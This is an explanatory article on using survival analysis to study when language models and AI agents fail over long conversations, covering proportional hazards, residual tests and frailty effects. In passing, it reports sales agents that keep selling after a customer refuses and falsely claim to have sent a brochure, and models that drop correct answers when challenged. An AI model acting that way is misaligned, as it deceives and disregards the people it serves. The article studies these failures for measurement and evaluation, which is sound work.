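# Whether the factors that drive model failure change over the course of long interactions

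## What does it mean for a risk factor to act the same at every turn?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often work over many exchanges. A person may talk to a chatbot for a whole evening, and an AI agent, a model that acts through tools such as a web browser, may take hundreds of steps on a single task. Researchers who study failures in these long interactions look for risk factors, such as the user's language, the topic, or a persona that a developer has assigned to the model. They usually report each factor's effect as one number, such as a doubling of the risk of failure. The methods come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, such as a patient's death or relapse or a machine's breakdown.

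Describing a risk factor's effect with one number for a whole conversation assumes that the factor multiplies the risk of failure by the same amount at every turn. If it doubles the risk at turn 2, it also doubles it at turn 40. Statisticians call this the proportional-hazards assumption. It may hold for language models, but nothing guarantees that it does. For example, a persona assigned in the first message could matter a great deal while that message is most of what the model has to go on, and hardly at all after forty exchanges.

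Developers already have reason to care about conversation length. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a statement about how ChatGPT handles users in distress, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period, it may offer an answer that goes against the safeguards. OpenAI gave no figures and did not say whether the decline was steeper for some users, topics or languages. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), the company described later updates meant to catch risk that emerges over time.

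### Counting to the first failure

A turn is one user message and the model's reply. In agent tasks, the equivalent unit is a step. At each turn, the model receives the new message and the earlier ones, up to the limit of its context window, which is the amount of text it can process at once. By turn 40, most of the input is usually the conversation so far.

Researchers must next define the failure event, which is the first turn at which the model does whatever they count as failing. Definitions differ a lot. In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) questioned nine models, kept only the conversations that opened with a correct answer, and then challenged that answer up to eight times with messages such as "Are you sure?" Their event is the first turn at which the model drops the correct answer. In *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text,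 the event is the first turn whose safety score falls below 2 on a scale from −3 to 3. *CulSTAR* (2026), which concerns cultural consistency, also counts turns differently. It includes only the turns to which a given cultural requirement applies, so its third turn may be the tenth turn of the conversation.

All these designs leave out whatever happens after the first failure. A model that fails at turn 3 and recovers at turn 4 looks the same as one that fails at turn 3 and never recovers.

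Some conversations end before any failure occurs, and statisticians call these censored. If a model holds its answer through all eight challenges, we know only that any failure would come after turn 8. Discarding such conversations would make the model look worse than it is, and counting them as permanently safe would make it look better. Survival methods count each conversation only for the turns observed. They assume that the end of observation carries no further information about when the failure would have come, which *Regression Models and Life-Tables* (Cox, 1972) calls a "rather strong assumption". A fixed limit of eight turns meets this condition, but logs of real chats may not, since a user may well give up because the conversation is going badly.

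Now let *T* stand for the turn of the first failure. The hazard at turn *t* is the chance of failing at that turn, among conversations that have reached it without failing:

h(t) = Pr(T = t | T ≥ t)

Survival, S(t), is the chance of getting through turn *t* with no failure so far. A conversation has to survive the first turn, then the second, and so on, so the chances multiply:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

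With a hazard of 10% at every turn, 73% of conversations survive three turns and only 35% survive ten. Long conversations have more turns in which to fail, so finding failures in a larger share of long conversations than short ones does not show that the hazard rises.

### A life table for sales agents

A life table applies this arithmetic to real counts. *R2A-Sales* (Qin and Zhao, 2026) tested whether AI sales agents keep to rules that they can state correctly when asked. Each of 12 configurations (eight models, plus four alternative prompts for one of them) went through 912 Chinese-language sales scenarios, for a total of 10,944 runs of at most six agent turns each. A failure is a recorded rule violation, such as continuing to sell after the customer has refused, or telling the customer that a brochure is on its way when the agent never sent one. Of these runs, 8,815 ended in unsafe failure.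 The rate is high partly because every scenario pushes the agent toward something its policy forbids or restricts.

The table below starts from the number of runs whose first violation came at each turn. For now, we assume that every run without a violation lasted all six turns.

| Turn | Runs with no failure yet | First failures at this turn | Share of all failures | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
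| 1 | 10,944 | 471 | 5.3% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 10,473 | 962 | 10.9% | 9.2% |
| 3 | 9,511 | 3,757 | 42.6% | 39.5% |
| 4 | 5,754 | 2,669 | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| 5 | 3,085 | 838 | 9.5% | 27.2% |
| 6 | 2,247 | 118 | 1.3% | 5.3% |

The last two columns are easy to confuse. The share divides the failures at a turn by all 8,815 failures, while the hazard divides them by the runs that could still fail. Turn 3 has the largest share, but turn 4 has a higher hazard. Turn 5 accounts for slightly fewer failures than turn 2, yet its hazard is about three times as high because fewer than a third of the runs can still fail by then. A chart of failures by turn can therefore suggest that the risk is falling even when the hazard is constant. If the hazard is 50% at every turn, half of all conversations fail at turn 1, a quarter at turn 2 and an eighth at turn 3.

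The assumption behind the table is not quite right, because six turns is a maximum. An agent can end a run safely before that by handing the customer over to a human, and Qin and Zhao describe one such run that ended at turn 2. Of the 2,129 runs without an unsafe failure, 560 used all six turns. The other 1,569 (1,312 that ended safely and 257 that broke down for technical reasons) may have stopped earlier. If they did, counting them in the later denominators makes the hazards from turn 2 onward too low. The error would be largest if all 1,569 had stopped right after turn 1, in which case the hazards at turns 2 to 6 would be about 11%, 47%, 64%, 55% and 17%. The true hazards lie somewhere between these figures and those in the table. Both sets show a steep rise at turn 3 and a low value at turn 6, but they differ on the order of turns 4 and 5.

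Much of the shape of the rise probably comes from the customer's script, so it would also be a mistake to attribute the rise to length itself. A fixed program plays the customer and applies pressure on a schedule. The most common failure, in 7,698 of the 9,632 runs that did not count as safe, was pressing on after the customer had set a boundary, which an agent cannot do until the customer has set one.

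### Cox's model and the free baseline

The life table pools all runs together. To bring in risk factors, Cox split the hazard into two parts:

h(t | x) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

Here *x* describes the factor, for instance 1 for conversations in which it is present and 0 for the rest. The baseline hazard h₀(t) is the hazard at turn *t* when every factor is at its reference value. The number β measures the factor's effect. Changing *x* from 0 to 1 multiplies the hazard by exp(β). This multiplier is the hazard ratio, which is the hazard with the factor divided by the hazard without it at the same turn. A β of 0.69 gives a ratio of about 2. The proportional-hazards assumption is that this ratio is the same at every turn, even though the baseline hazard can change.

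Cox assumed nothing about the baseline. His method works "whatever the form" of h₀(t) because it looks only at the moments when something fails. If two conversations are still running, one with the factor and one without, and exactly one of them fails, a hazard ratio of 2 means the chance that it is the one with the factor is 2 in 3. This holds whether failures at that moment are common or rare, because the baseline appears in both hazards and cancels. Cox's method makes this comparison at every failure, across all the conversations still running, and picks the β that best fits which ones failed. Changes in the baseline over time therefore don't affect the estimate of β.

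When time is counted in turns, multiplying the hazard can give a probability above 100%. In the sales data, the hazard at turn 4 is at least 46%, so a factor that tripled it would push it past 100%. This matters less in medicine, where the hazard on any one day is small. For time that comes in whole units, Cox proposed a version of his model in which factors multiply the odds, h/(1 − h), instead of the hazard, h.

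Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, fitted a model of this type to 84,540 runs of an AI version of the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, the agent either waits or takes the smaller reward, which counts as failure. They gave each step its own baseline, so the overall risk could vary freely from step to step, but fitted only one coefficient for each factor. The odds of giving in were 8.65 times as high for agents with a child persona as for agents with an adult persona, and the model applies this same ratio at all 20 steps. Roughly a third of all failures came at the first step, so the estimate depends heavily on that step.

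A constant odds ratio also differs from a constant hazard ratio when hazards are large. The odds ratio of 8.65, for example, raises a baseline hazard of 1% to about 8%, a hazard ratio of 8, but raises a baseline of 20% to about 68%, a hazard ratio of 3.4. So a factor can act the same at every turn on one scale but not on the other. The two ratios are nearly equal when hazards stay at a few percent.

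### What a single ratio hides

Two invented factors make the assumption concrete. Both act on a baseline hazard that falls from 10% to 5% to 2% over three turns.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Failed by the end of turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline hazard | 10% | 5% | 2% | 16% |
| Hazard with the steady factor | 20% | 10% | 4% | 31% |
| Ratio to baseline | 2 | 2 | 2 | |
| Hazard with the fading factor | 20% | 5% | 1% | 25% |
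| Ratio to baseline | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | |

The steady factor satisfies the assumption, even though the hazard when it is present falls by four fifths over time. The fading factor is indistinguishable from the steady one at turn 1, when both double the risk, but it violates the assumption because it has no effect at turn 2 and halves the risk at turn 3.

Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 conversations with the fading factor and 1,000 without, and summarizes the factor's effect in one ratio. A standard weighted average, which gives the most weight to turns with many failures, is about 1.6. That ratio is wrong for all three turns, and at turn 3 it indicates extra risk when conversations with the factor have become safer than the rest. An operator who trusted it would keep extra checks on those safer conversations. A factor that is harmless early and dangerous late is more worrying, because its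 average effect can look mild when most failures happen early, as they do in many studies.

The average also depends on when the researcher ends the study. Ending the same invented study after turn 1 gives a ratio of 2, and ending it after turn 2 gives 1.7, even though the factor itself hasn't changed. *Comparative effectiveness research with average hazard for censored time-to-event outcomes*, a medical statistics paper, describes this as a general defect. When the true ratio varies, the single ratio from Cox's model reflects the censoring in that study, so it carries over poorly to other settings. Two teams could test the same model and the same factor, one for 8 turns and one for 20, and report different effects even if neither made a mistake.

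Li and colleagues found signs that the effect of an abrupt change of meaning between consecutive user messages varied with the turn. They still reported the hazard ratios from Cox's model, about 4.7 for GPT-4o, as descriptive summaries of average effects, and relied on other models for their main conclusions about how failure unfolds. That is a fair use of the ratios, but an operator can't learn from them what such a change does at turn 7. *Standardised survival probabilities*, a guide to reporting medical studies, is more critical of the practice, arguing that a single ratio is uninformative and can badly mislead when proportionality fails.

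Even a truly constant hazard ratio is easy to mistake for the ratio of total risks. The steady factor doubles the hazard at every turn, but it raises the total share of failures from 16% to 31%, slightly less than double. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* (Dumas and Stensrud, 2025) gives a medical example in which a treatment halves the hazard every year, but the five-year risk is still 53% of what it would be without treatment. The difference between the two ratios grows with longer observation and more frequent events. In a setting like the sales benchmark, where about 81% of runs fail, no factor could double the total, however strongly it acted at each turn, because the total can't exceed 100%.

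### Three claims that sound alike

"Things change as the conversation goes on" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

The baseline hazard can change over a conversation. OpenAI's statement that safety training may degrade as the exchange grows describes this kind of change. The remedy would be to shorten conversations, restart them, or monitor all of them more closely after a certain point.

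It can mean that a factor's effect changes, so that its hazard ratio at turn 40 differs from its ratio at turn 2. This is the only one of the three that contradicts the proportional-hazards assumption. It can be true while the baseline stays perfectly flat: with a baseline of 5% at every turn, a factor that gives 10%, then 5%, then 2.5% has a fading effect and nothing else has moved. If effects do change, a risk score needs different weights at different turns. (A change in the measured ratio can also come from the mix of conversations still running, with no change in what the factor does to any one of them.)

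The kind of failure can also change during an interaction. A sales agent might make false promises in the early turns and ignore refusals in the later ones, with the same total hazard at every turn. A safeguard against false promises would then be useless in the later turns. A change in the kind of failure can also change a factor's effect on the total hazard. Suppose the total hazard is 10% at every turn. Early on, false promises account for 8 percentage points and ignored refusals for 2, and later these amounts are reversed. A factor that doubles only false promises raises the total to 18% early on and 12% later. The factor's hazard ratio for all failures combined falls from 1.8 to 1.2, even though it doubles false promises throughout.

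A model with constant hazard ratios can be right even if long conversations are riskier, because the baseline hazard can rise while a factor's effect relative to it stays the same. In the sales data the hazard goes up about tenfold between turn 1 and turn 4, and some factor could still multiply it by exactly 1.5 at both turns. Testing whether a ratio is constant requires comparing runs with and without the factor at early turns and again at late ones. A single curve for all runs together is not enough, and neither is a general report that safeguards weaken with length. The comparison also has to cover the same turns as the claim. Li and colleagues stopped at 8 turns, Qin and Zhao at 6, and Bogdanov and colleagues at 20, so anyone who applies their ratios at turn 40 is extrapolating.

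## How can a test show that a factor's effect changes with the turn?

The most direct method is to split the observations into an early and a late period, estimate the hazard ratio in each, and test whether the ratios differ by more than chance would explain. When Cox introduced his model, he tried it on the remission times of 42 leukaemia patients, half of whom were taking the drug 6-MP. Iwagami, Ishimaru and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, split the same data at week 10. The relapse hazard of patients without the drug was 3.6 times that of patients with it before week 10, and 6.1 times afterward.

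There were only 18 relapses in the early period and 12 in the late one, too few to establish whether the drug became more protective with time, as it appeared to. The late ratio is 1.7 times the early one, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.34 to 8.5, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of two thirds to an eightfold rise. If the ratio had never changed, a gap at least this large would appear in about half of such studies (p = 0.51). Iwagami and colleagues warn against taking a large p-value as support for proportional hazards, particularly in small data sets.

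Researchers also need to choose the boundary between the periods before they see the results. *Using Time-Dependent Covariates in the Cox Model*, a guide to survival analysis in the programming language R, splits a cancer data set into periods after a plot has shown the effect fading, and cautions that a test of the difference between those periods is biased.

### Letting the ratio drift

Cox checked his leukaemia result by adding a term that multiplies the factor by time:

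h(t | x) = h₀(t) × exp(βx + γx(t − 10))

Here *x* is 1 for patients without the drug and 0 for the others. The hazard ratio is exp(β) at week 10, and it changes by a factor of exp(γ) with each further week. If γ is zero, the hazards are proportional. Cox found almost no sign of a trend, with 95% limits for γ of about −0.12 and 0.14. Those limits are per week, so over ten weeks the ratio could still shrink by 70% or quadruple.

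This test can only detect a steady drift in one direction. Cox concluded only that a marked departure from proportional hazards was unlikely to be "a smooth monotonic change". In a study of conversations, the test could easily miss that a factor mattered a lot in turns 5 to 8 and very little before or after.

A common programming mistake is to multiply the factor by each conversation's final length instead of by the time of each failure being compared. A conversation has a large final length because it survived, so this mistake uses survival to predict survival. According to the R guide, people have made it so often that the software now stops with an error message.

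### Comparing each failure with what the model expects

The Schoenfeld residual test starts from an ordinary Cox model, which assumes that the factor's hazard ratio is the same at every turn. At each failure, the model gives the probability that the failed conversation had the factor, given which conversations were still running. The residual is 1 minus that probability if the failed conversation had the factor, and 0 minus that probability if it did not.

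The invented fading factor from earlier has hazard ratios of 2, 1 and 0.5 over three turns and a single Cox ratio of about 1.58. The groups with and without the factor are equal in size at turn 1, so under the Cox model, 1.58 out of every 2.58 failures at that turn, or 61%, should come from conversations with the factor.

| Turn | Still running, with and without the factor | Expected share of failures with the factor | Actual share | Average residual |
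|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 and 1,000 | 61% | 67% | +0.05 |
| 2 | 800 and 900 | 58% | 47% | −0.11 |
| 3 | 760 and 855 | 58% | 31% | −0.28 |

If the ratio were constant, the residuals would scatter around zero at every turn. Here they slope downward because the single ratio is too low for turn 1 and too high for turns 2 and 3.

Grambsch and Therneau (1994), in *Proportional Hazards Tests and Diagnostics Based on Weighted Residuals*, showed that a smoothed plot of suitably scaled residuals reveals how the coefficient β changes over time. To scale the residuals in the table, we divide each average residual by p(1 − p), where p is the expected share. Adding the fitted β of 0.46 to each result and converting back to ratios gives about 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, the ratios we started with.

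The usual test fits a straight line through the residuals and checks whether its slope is zero. Grambsch and Therneau found that many other tests, including Cox's, are closely related to fitting such a line. All of these tests can miss effects that rise and then fall, so analysts should look at the plot as well as the p-value.

The R guide applies the test to 137 cancer patients, 128 of whom died. The factor is the Karnofsky score, a rating of how well a patient can function, recorded at the start. Early on, patients with a score of 40 had about 5.7 times the hazard of patients with a score of 75. By day 200, the ratio was close to 1, and the residual test gives a p-value of 0.001. The guide offers two possible explanations. One is that most of the patients with low scores had already died. The other is that a score more than six months old no longer describes the patient. The same could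 happen with anything researchers measure once, at the start of a conversation.

### One row for every turn

Conversations fail at whole turns, often many at the same turn. Moest, in a thesis on discrete-time survival models, points out that such ties cause problems for methods designed for continuous time. The alternative is a regression with one row of data for every turn of every conversation. A conversation that fails at turn 3 becomes three rows with the outcomes 0, 0 and 1. One that survives all eight turns of a study becomes eight rows of 0. An ordinary logistic regression on these rows can then include factor-by-turn terms:

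log(h / (1 − h)) = αₜ + βx + γₜx

The αₜ terms give each turn its own baseline. β is the factor's effect at a reference turn, and γₜ is the difference between its effect at turn *t* and at the reference turn. To test whether the effect changes, the analyst fits the model with and without the γₜ terms and checks whether they improve the fit more than chance would. In a study with many turns, estimates of a separate γ for each turn would be very imprecise, so a single trend or an early-versus-late term is more practical.

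Rodríguez explains in *Discrete Time Models* that the method can treat eight rows from one conversation as eight observations without assuming that the rows are independent. The chance of surviving eight turns is the product of eight conditional chances, so the calculation is the same as for eight separate observations. Tutz and Schmid's textbook *Modeling Discrete Time-to-Event Data* covers this family of models at length.

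In the marshmallow study, Bogdanov and colleagues left out the γₜ terms, although more than 8,000 failures after the first step provided plenty of data to include them.

### The answer depends on the scale

A logistic regression tests whether the odds ratio, rather than the hazard ratio, is constant. The difference matters in the marshmallow study, where about 6% of all runs failed at the first step and an average of less than 1% failed at each later step. The table applies the odds ratio of 8.65 for child personas to baseline hazards of roughly those sizes.

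| Baseline hazard | Hazard with the factor | Odds ratio | Hazard ratio | Complementary log-log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 36% | 8.65 | 5.9 | 7.1 |
| 1% | 8% | 8.65 | 8.0 | 8.3 |

The hazard ratio grows by about a third as the baseline falls from 6% to 1%, so two analysts who measure the effect differently could correctly reach opposite conclusions about whether it changes.

The last column comes from a third type of model, in which the factor raises the chance of surviving each turn to a power:

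1 − h(t | x = 1) = (1 − h₀(t))^ψ

With ψ = 2, a conversation is as likely to survive one turn with the factor as two turns without it. Rodríguez derives this model by assuming a constant hazard ratio in continuous time and then recording only the interval in which each failure happened. That makes it the natural choice for patients who see a doctor once a year but could relapse on any day. A chatbot can't fail between turns, so this reasoning doesn't determine which scale to use for conversations. Researchers should say which scale they used and, when hazards exceed a few percent, check whether the change also appears on another scale.

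Reversals are easier to interpret. If a factor raises the hazard early and lowers it later, its ratio crosses 1 on all three scales. For example, in *Variables with time-varying effects and the Cox model*, a tutorial using breast cancer data, the residual plots suggest that negative hormone receptor status increased the risk of metastases early on and was protective afterwards.

### Factors that stretch or shrink time

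In an accelerated failure time model, a factor multiplies time instead of the hazard. If it halves the time to failure, the share of conversations still without a failure is as low at turn 5 as it would otherwise be at turn 10. The Weibull version, one of the most widely used, is also a proportional hazards model, so its fitting well is not evidence against proportional hazards.

A Weibull model has these survival and hazard functions:

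S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

h(t) = (k/λ) × (t/λ)^(k−1)

The shape parameter *k* determines whether the hazard rises (above 1), stays constant (1) or falls (below 1). The scale λ determines how quickly failures come. If we measure time in units of the baseline scale, a factor *z* enters through λ = exp(θz), and substituting this into the hazard gives:

h(t) = k × t^(k−1) × exp(−kθz)

The factor appears only in the last term, which does not contain *t*. It therefore multiplies the hazard by exp(−kθz) at every moment, as the proportional-hazards model assumes. When *k* is 2, a factor that halves the time to failure quadruples the hazard throughout. The hazard ratio would change over time only if the factor also changed *k*. Cox pointed out this equivalence in 1972 and added that failure times alone cannot distinguish the two models when the distribution is Weibull.

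Other accelerated failure time models have hazard ratios that change with the turn. The table shows the ratios for a factor that halves the time to failure. The log-logistic and log-normal models have a baseline median of 10 turns. The Weibull and log-logistic models have *k* = 2, and in the log-normal model the logarithm of time has a standard deviation of 1.

| Turn | Weibull | Log-logistic | Log-normal |
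|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

In the log-logistic model, the factor's odds ratio for having failed by a given turn is constant, but its hazard ratio moves toward 1 in later turns. The hazard ratio also fades in the log-normal model. If either model fits better than the Weibull, that is some evidence that the factor's effect fades, but the better fit could also come from the different shape of the model's baseline hazard.

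Li and colleagues attribute the better predictions of their accelerated failure time models partly to the failure of proportional hazards. But the Weibull version they selected also assumes proportional hazards, and it predicted at least as well as the other two. Their evidence that effects change with the turn therefore has to come from their residual tests.

### How many late failures a test needs

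The precision of a hazard ratio depends mainly on the number of failures, not the number of conversations. If half of the conversations still running have the factor, Cox's formulas imply that each failure adds about ½ × ½ = ¼ to the information about the log hazard ratio, β. After *d* failures, the variance of the estimate of β is therefore about 4/*d*.

Suppose that a factor's hazard ratio falls from 2 in the early turns to 1 in the late turns, with *d* failures in each period. On the log scale, the fall is log 2, or 0.693. The variance of the difference between the two log ratios is 4/d + 4/d = 8/d. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs it to be about 2.8 standard errors in size (1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for power). This gives:

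d = 8 × 2.8² / 0.693² ≈ 131

So the study needs about 131 failures in each period, or about 262 in total, to show that the effect changes. By the same calculation, about 66 failures in total would show that a constant ratio of 2 differs from 1, so detecting a change in an effect takes about four times as many failures as detecting the effect itself.

Late failures are usually scarcer than early ones. At a hazard of 1% per turn, about 3.9% of conversations fail over four turns, so 131 late failures require about 3,300 conversations that are still running when the late period begins. Extra early failures reduce the number of late failures needed, but even with a perfect estimate of the early ratio, the study would need about 66, from nearly 1,700 conversations. With 131 early failures and 20 late ones, the chance of detecting the fall in the ratio is only about 30%.

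The same formula explains the leukaemia result. With 18 early and 12 late relapses, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the ratio changes about eightfold. The figures for conversations are probably too optimistic, because AI studies often reuse the same questions or scenarios, and conversations that share them provide less information than unrelated ones. A non-significant test on a few dozen late failures is very weak evidence that a factor's effect stayed the same.

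In very large data sets, by contrast, a test can detect even small changes. *Code Lifespan Survival Analysis (CLSA)* (2026), a study of how long lines of source code last before someone changes or deletes them, found violations for 10 of 15 factors, with p-values as small as 10⁻⁴³. Such a small p-value leaves no real doubt that the ratio changes, but the change itself could be small. The result can also depend on how a factor is defined. An earlier version of one factor, based on the variety of characters in a line, had produced a larger violation than any of the ten. When the researchers used the number of tokens (the words and symbols in the line) instead, the test no longer found a violation (p = 0.34).

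The choice of test also affects the result. *Assessing violations of the proportional hazards assumption in Cox regression* (Hiller, Marshall and Dunn, 2015) applied four methods to five factors in data from 6,248 trial patients, and the methods agreed on only two.

### What to report instead of one ratio

Both the R guide and Iwagami and colleagues stress that proportional hazards never hold exactly in real data, so a study should show how much the hazard ratio changes. It should report separate ratios for periods chosen in advance, each with its confidence interval and number of failures. An operator can learn much more from "2.0 in turns 1 to 4 and 1.1 in turns 5 to 8, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.4" than from "no significant violation", because the interval shows that the study can't rule out a strong late effect.

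A second useful number is the restricted mean survival time, the average number of turns that a conversation completes without failure, up to a fixed limit. It is the area under the survival curve. For whole turns, this is the sum of the survival chances:

S(1) + S(2) + … + S(limit)

With the invented baseline from earlier, conversations complete an average of 2.59 out of 3 turns. The fading factor lowers this to 2.31, a reduction of 0.28 turns. This difference is a correct summary whether or not the hazard ratio is constant. In the marshmallow study, the overall average was 16.47 out of 20 steps, with almost no difference between agents that could see their peers' choices (16.48) and agents that could not (16.47).

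The restricted mean depends on the limit, so studies with different limits are not directly comparable. It also doesn't show when a factor has its effect. A factor that causes a few failures at turn 1 can lower the mean as much as one that causes many failures near the end, so an operator would need the ratios by period to decide when to add checks.

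## Can the mix of surviving conversations make a constant effect look as if it changes?

Separate ratios for early and late turns can still mislead, because the late turns contain a different mix of conversations. Fragile conversations tend to fail first, so most of those that reach the late turns are sturdy. A factor that raises the risk of failure makes the fragile ones drop out faster. After several turns, the surviving conversations with the factor can be so much sturdier than those without it that the factor looks weaker than it is, or even protective.

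Suppose a model works in two languages. In language A, half of the conversations are fragile, with a hazard of 20% at every turn, and half are sturdy, with a hazard of 1%. Language B doubles both hazards, to 40% and 2%. Researchers can't see which conversations are fragile, so they measure only the pooled hazard in each language.

| Turn | Fragile share, language A | Fragile share, language B | Pooled hazard, A | Pooled hazard, B | Ratio |
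|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 10.5% | 21.0% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 40% | 27% | 8.5% | 12.4% | 1.45 |
| 5 | 30% | 12% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 1.00 |
| 6 | 26% | 8% | 5.9% | 5.0% | 0.85 |
| 9 | 15% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% | 0.70 |
| 15 | 5% | 0.1% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 1.06 |
| 30 | 0.2% | 0% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.92 |

By turn 6, language B looks safer than language A, although it doubles the risk of failure in every conversation. The ratio climbs back toward 2 after turn 9 because by then the last fragile conversations in language A are failing too. A study that stopped at turn 8 would show a harmful effect that reverses. With enough data, a residual test would confirm the reversal with a very small p-value.

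Statisticians disagree about whether a hazard ratio like 0.85 describes an effect. In *How to interpret hazard ratios*, Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026) argue that it describes a population-level effect, because it compares the hazard among survivors if everyone used language B with the hazard among survivors if everyone used language A. Dumas and Stensrud object that these are different sets of survivors, and prefer to compare survival. In the example, 60% of conversations in language A get through six turns, compared with 47% in language B, so language B is clearly riskier.

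An operator choosing which running conversations to watch at turn 6 should use the 0.85, because the surviving conversations in language B do fail less often than those in language A. The 2 is the right number for deciding whether to move a conversation from B to A.

Demographers encountered this problem long before AI researchers did. In *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979) used "frailty" to mean an unmeasured multiplier on a person's hazard. They concluded that methods that ignore differences in frailty underestimate the mortality gap between populations. In *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, Vaupel and Yashin (1985) suggested that the earlier deaths of frailer people may partly explain why some disadvantaged populations appear to have lower death rates than advantaged ones at old ages.

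Sorting also changes the overall hazard. Vaupel and Yashin point out that the rate at which former prisoners reoffend falls with time since release. This could happen even if each person's risk stayed constant, because those most likely to reoffend drop out of the count first. In the language example, the pooled hazard in A falls from 10.5% to 1% without any conversation becoming safer. This possibility is central to the dispute over whether AI agents' risk of failure falls during a task.

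### How fast the ratio drifts

If we assume a particular distribution of frailty, we can calculate the drift exactly. Suppose each conversation has hazard z × h₀(t), where the frailty *z* has an average of 1 and a variance of θ. Suppose also that *z* follows a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive numbers. Let H₀ be the baseline hazard added up over the time so far. Vaupel and Missov (2014), in *Unobserved population heterogeneity*, show that the average frailty of the conversations still running is then:

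1 / (1 + θH₀)

A factor with a true hazard ratio of *r* makes the accumulated hazard *r* times as large, so in conversations with the factor the average frailty falls faster, to 1 / (1 + θrH₀). Multiplying each average by its own hazard and dividing gives the ratio that researchers observe:

observed ratio = r(1 + θH₀) / (1 + θrH₀)

At the start H₀ is zero and the observed ratio is *r*. As H₀ grows, the ratio tends to 1, however large *r* is. With *r* = 2 and θ = 1, it is 1.8 when 9% of the conversations without the factor have failed, 1.5 when a third have failed and 1.3 when half have. (The formula treats time as continuous, so it is only approximate when hazards per turn are large.)

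The same model gives a second version of the formula, which is easier to use on real data:

observed ratio = r × (survival with the factor / survival without it)^θ

Researchers can use the survival rates with and without the factor in their own results to calculate how much frailty would explain a fading effect. For example, if 60% of conversations survive without the factor and 47% survive with it, frailty can explain a fall in the ratio from 2 to 1.2 only if θ is about 2, meaning that the standard deviation of frailty is 1.4 times its average. Researchers can then judge whether their test items differ that much.

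Under this model, the ratio never drops below 1 if frailty varies equally in both groups. Balan and Putter (2019), in *Nonproportional hazards and unobserved heterogeneity in clustered survival data*, therefore treat a reversal as a sign that the effect itself has changed. A reversal is a useful clue but not proof. The ratio in the language example reverses because the conversations fall into two sharply separated groups, and Vaupel and Missov show that the gamma model also produces a reversal if frailty varies more in the group with the factor.

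Sorting can also make a constant effect seem to grow stronger, if the factor affects some cases more than others. Dumas and Stensrud describe a hypothetical drug that halves the hazard for one type of tumour and does nothing for another, more dangerous type. The patients it can't help die sooner, so the pooled ratio falls from 0.83 in the first year to 0.78 in the fifth, as if the drug were becoming more effective. Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies*, hold that sorting can't do this because it pulls ratios toward 1, but they assume that the factor acts equally on everyone.

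### When the distortion is large

Miguel Hernán's "The Hazards of Hazard Ratios" (2010) made the problem widely known among epidemiologists. His example was a trial of hormone therapy in which the hazard ratio for heart disease fell from 1.81 in the first year to about 0.70 after six years. Hernán argued that sorting could produce such a pattern even if the treatment was harmful throughout.

Abrahamowicz and colleagues checked whether a changing mix of survivors could have made a constant effect look as if it changed in that trial. They simulated 6,000 trials of the same size with a constant true ratio of 1.81, most of them with a hidden trait that multiplied the hazard by 25. None produced a late ratio as low as 0.70. Only about 2% of the women in the real trial had developed heart disease, so the mix of survivors had changed little. A better partial explanation was that 42% of the women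 assigned to hormones had stopped taking them. Something similar could happen if researchers label conversations by their opening language and some users later switch languages.

In a more general set of simulations, half of the participants had the hidden trait and the treatment doubled everyone's hazard. If the trait multiplied the hazard by 5, the estimated hazard ratio for year 10 was about 1.5 on average. With a multiplier of 10, it was about 1.2. The average estimate fell below 1 at some point only with multipliers of 20 or more. When fewer than 15% of participants had the event, even a multiplier of 10 left the ratio at about 1.8 or higher.

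These results are reassuring for medicine, where Abrahamowicz and colleagues say that effects of 15-fold or more are almost unheard of, but less so for AI benchmarks. Most of the sales runs failed within six turns, so there could be a lot of sorting. Test items can also differ enormously in difficulty. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of data from the evaluation group METR on AI agents' repeated attempts at the same tasks. In 83% of cases, an agent's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. When agents nearly always fail some items and almost never fail others, a 20-fold difference in hazard is quite plausible.

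Data with one run per item can't show whether an effect changes or only appears to. Post, van den Heuvel and Putter (2022) show in *The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized* that any observed hazard ratio is compatible with any true one unless researchers add assumptions that they can't test. Conversely, Bartlett and colleagues note that a ratio can look constant in the pooled data even when the effects within each group change.

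### Factors that build up over a conversation

A second trap involves anything that accumulates, such as the number of topic changes. Suppose that in each turn the user has a 20% chance of changing the topic, and the model then has a 10% chance of failing, whether or not the topic has changed. A researcher follows each conversation until the model fails or ten turns have passed, then compares conversations with at least one topic change to those with none. The model fails in 55% of the conversations with a topic change and 88% of those without one.

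Changing the topic has no effect, but it looks strongly protective because a conversation that fails at turn 1 has had only one chance to include a change, while one that lasts ten turns has had ten. The researcher is therefore explaining the length of a conversation with a factor that itself depends on that length.

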